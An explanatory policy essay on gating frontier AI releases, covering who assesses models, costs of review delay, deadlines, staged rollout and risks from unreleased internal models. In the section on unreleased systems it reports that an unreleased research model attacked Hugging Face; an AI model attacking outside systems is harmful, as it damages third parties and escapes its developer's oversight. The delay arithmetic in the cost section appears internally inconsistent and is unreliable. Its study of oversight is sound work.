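The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's role under the executive order, because the agency both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and no outsider can catch its errors. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't take money from AI developers, assess models before the government decides. These centres depend on the same government agencies for their contracts, so they would be more independent of developers such as OpenAI than of the NSA.

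### The cost of waiting

A release gate delays good systems as well as bad ones, and people can die waiting for a good one. If the benefit of 10 million arrives evenly over a year, a 30-day review costs about 0.8 million. Holding back a system with a true 2% chance of failure saves 10 million on average, so the review is worthwhile if it has better than about a one in twelve chance of catching such a system. If failure would cost only 50 million, no estimated chance of failure below 20% should stop the release, and most reviews would be a waste.

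Setting a deadline for pre-release tests limits delays but makes the tests a weaker safeguard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory CAISI tests before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the tests weren't finished in time, so the protection would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up. The institute suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, since there are only about five leading developers.

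Deadlines may weaken a regulator's review even when the regulator has a veto. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed some of the data.

Fixed procedures also favour companies that can afford them. Fortune reported that smaller AI developers feared the American rules would entrench the big companies' "government-approved" models. A release requirement that applied only to systems above a certain level of danger would exempt most small firms, but somebody would first have to measure how dangerous each system was.

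Releasing a system in stages can reduce both the delay and the harm. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in about a day because the model ran on its own computers. A hospital can run a program silently before relying on it, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's newer sepsis model. Neither precaution works if anyone can download the model, because the developer can't get the copies back, or if a failure does all its damage on the first day. The case for outside approval before release is strongest in these two situations.

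### Systems that nobody has released

A release gate cannot prevent harm that happens before a release. According to Fortune (2026), one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unreleased research system more capable than anything OpenAI was selling at the time. Even a careful reviewer of OpenAI's products would not yet have seen it. Strict release rules could make the problem worse if companies respond by keeping their strongest models for internal use, where fewer outsiders can examine them.

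Some rules already apply before release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models that cross its highest danger threshold, whether or not the company plans to release them. The Illinois law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), requires large developers' safety frameworks to address the risks of using models internally. But the federal executive order counts its 30 days back from a planned release, so the period would never begin for a model that a company never plans to release.

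It would be better to base the trigger on what the system is about to be able to do. For example, a developer could need a second approval before giving a new model internet access, letting thousands of copies run together, or using it for the company's own security. An outside engineer with the power to refuse approval might have caught the misconfiguration in Anthropic's test environments.
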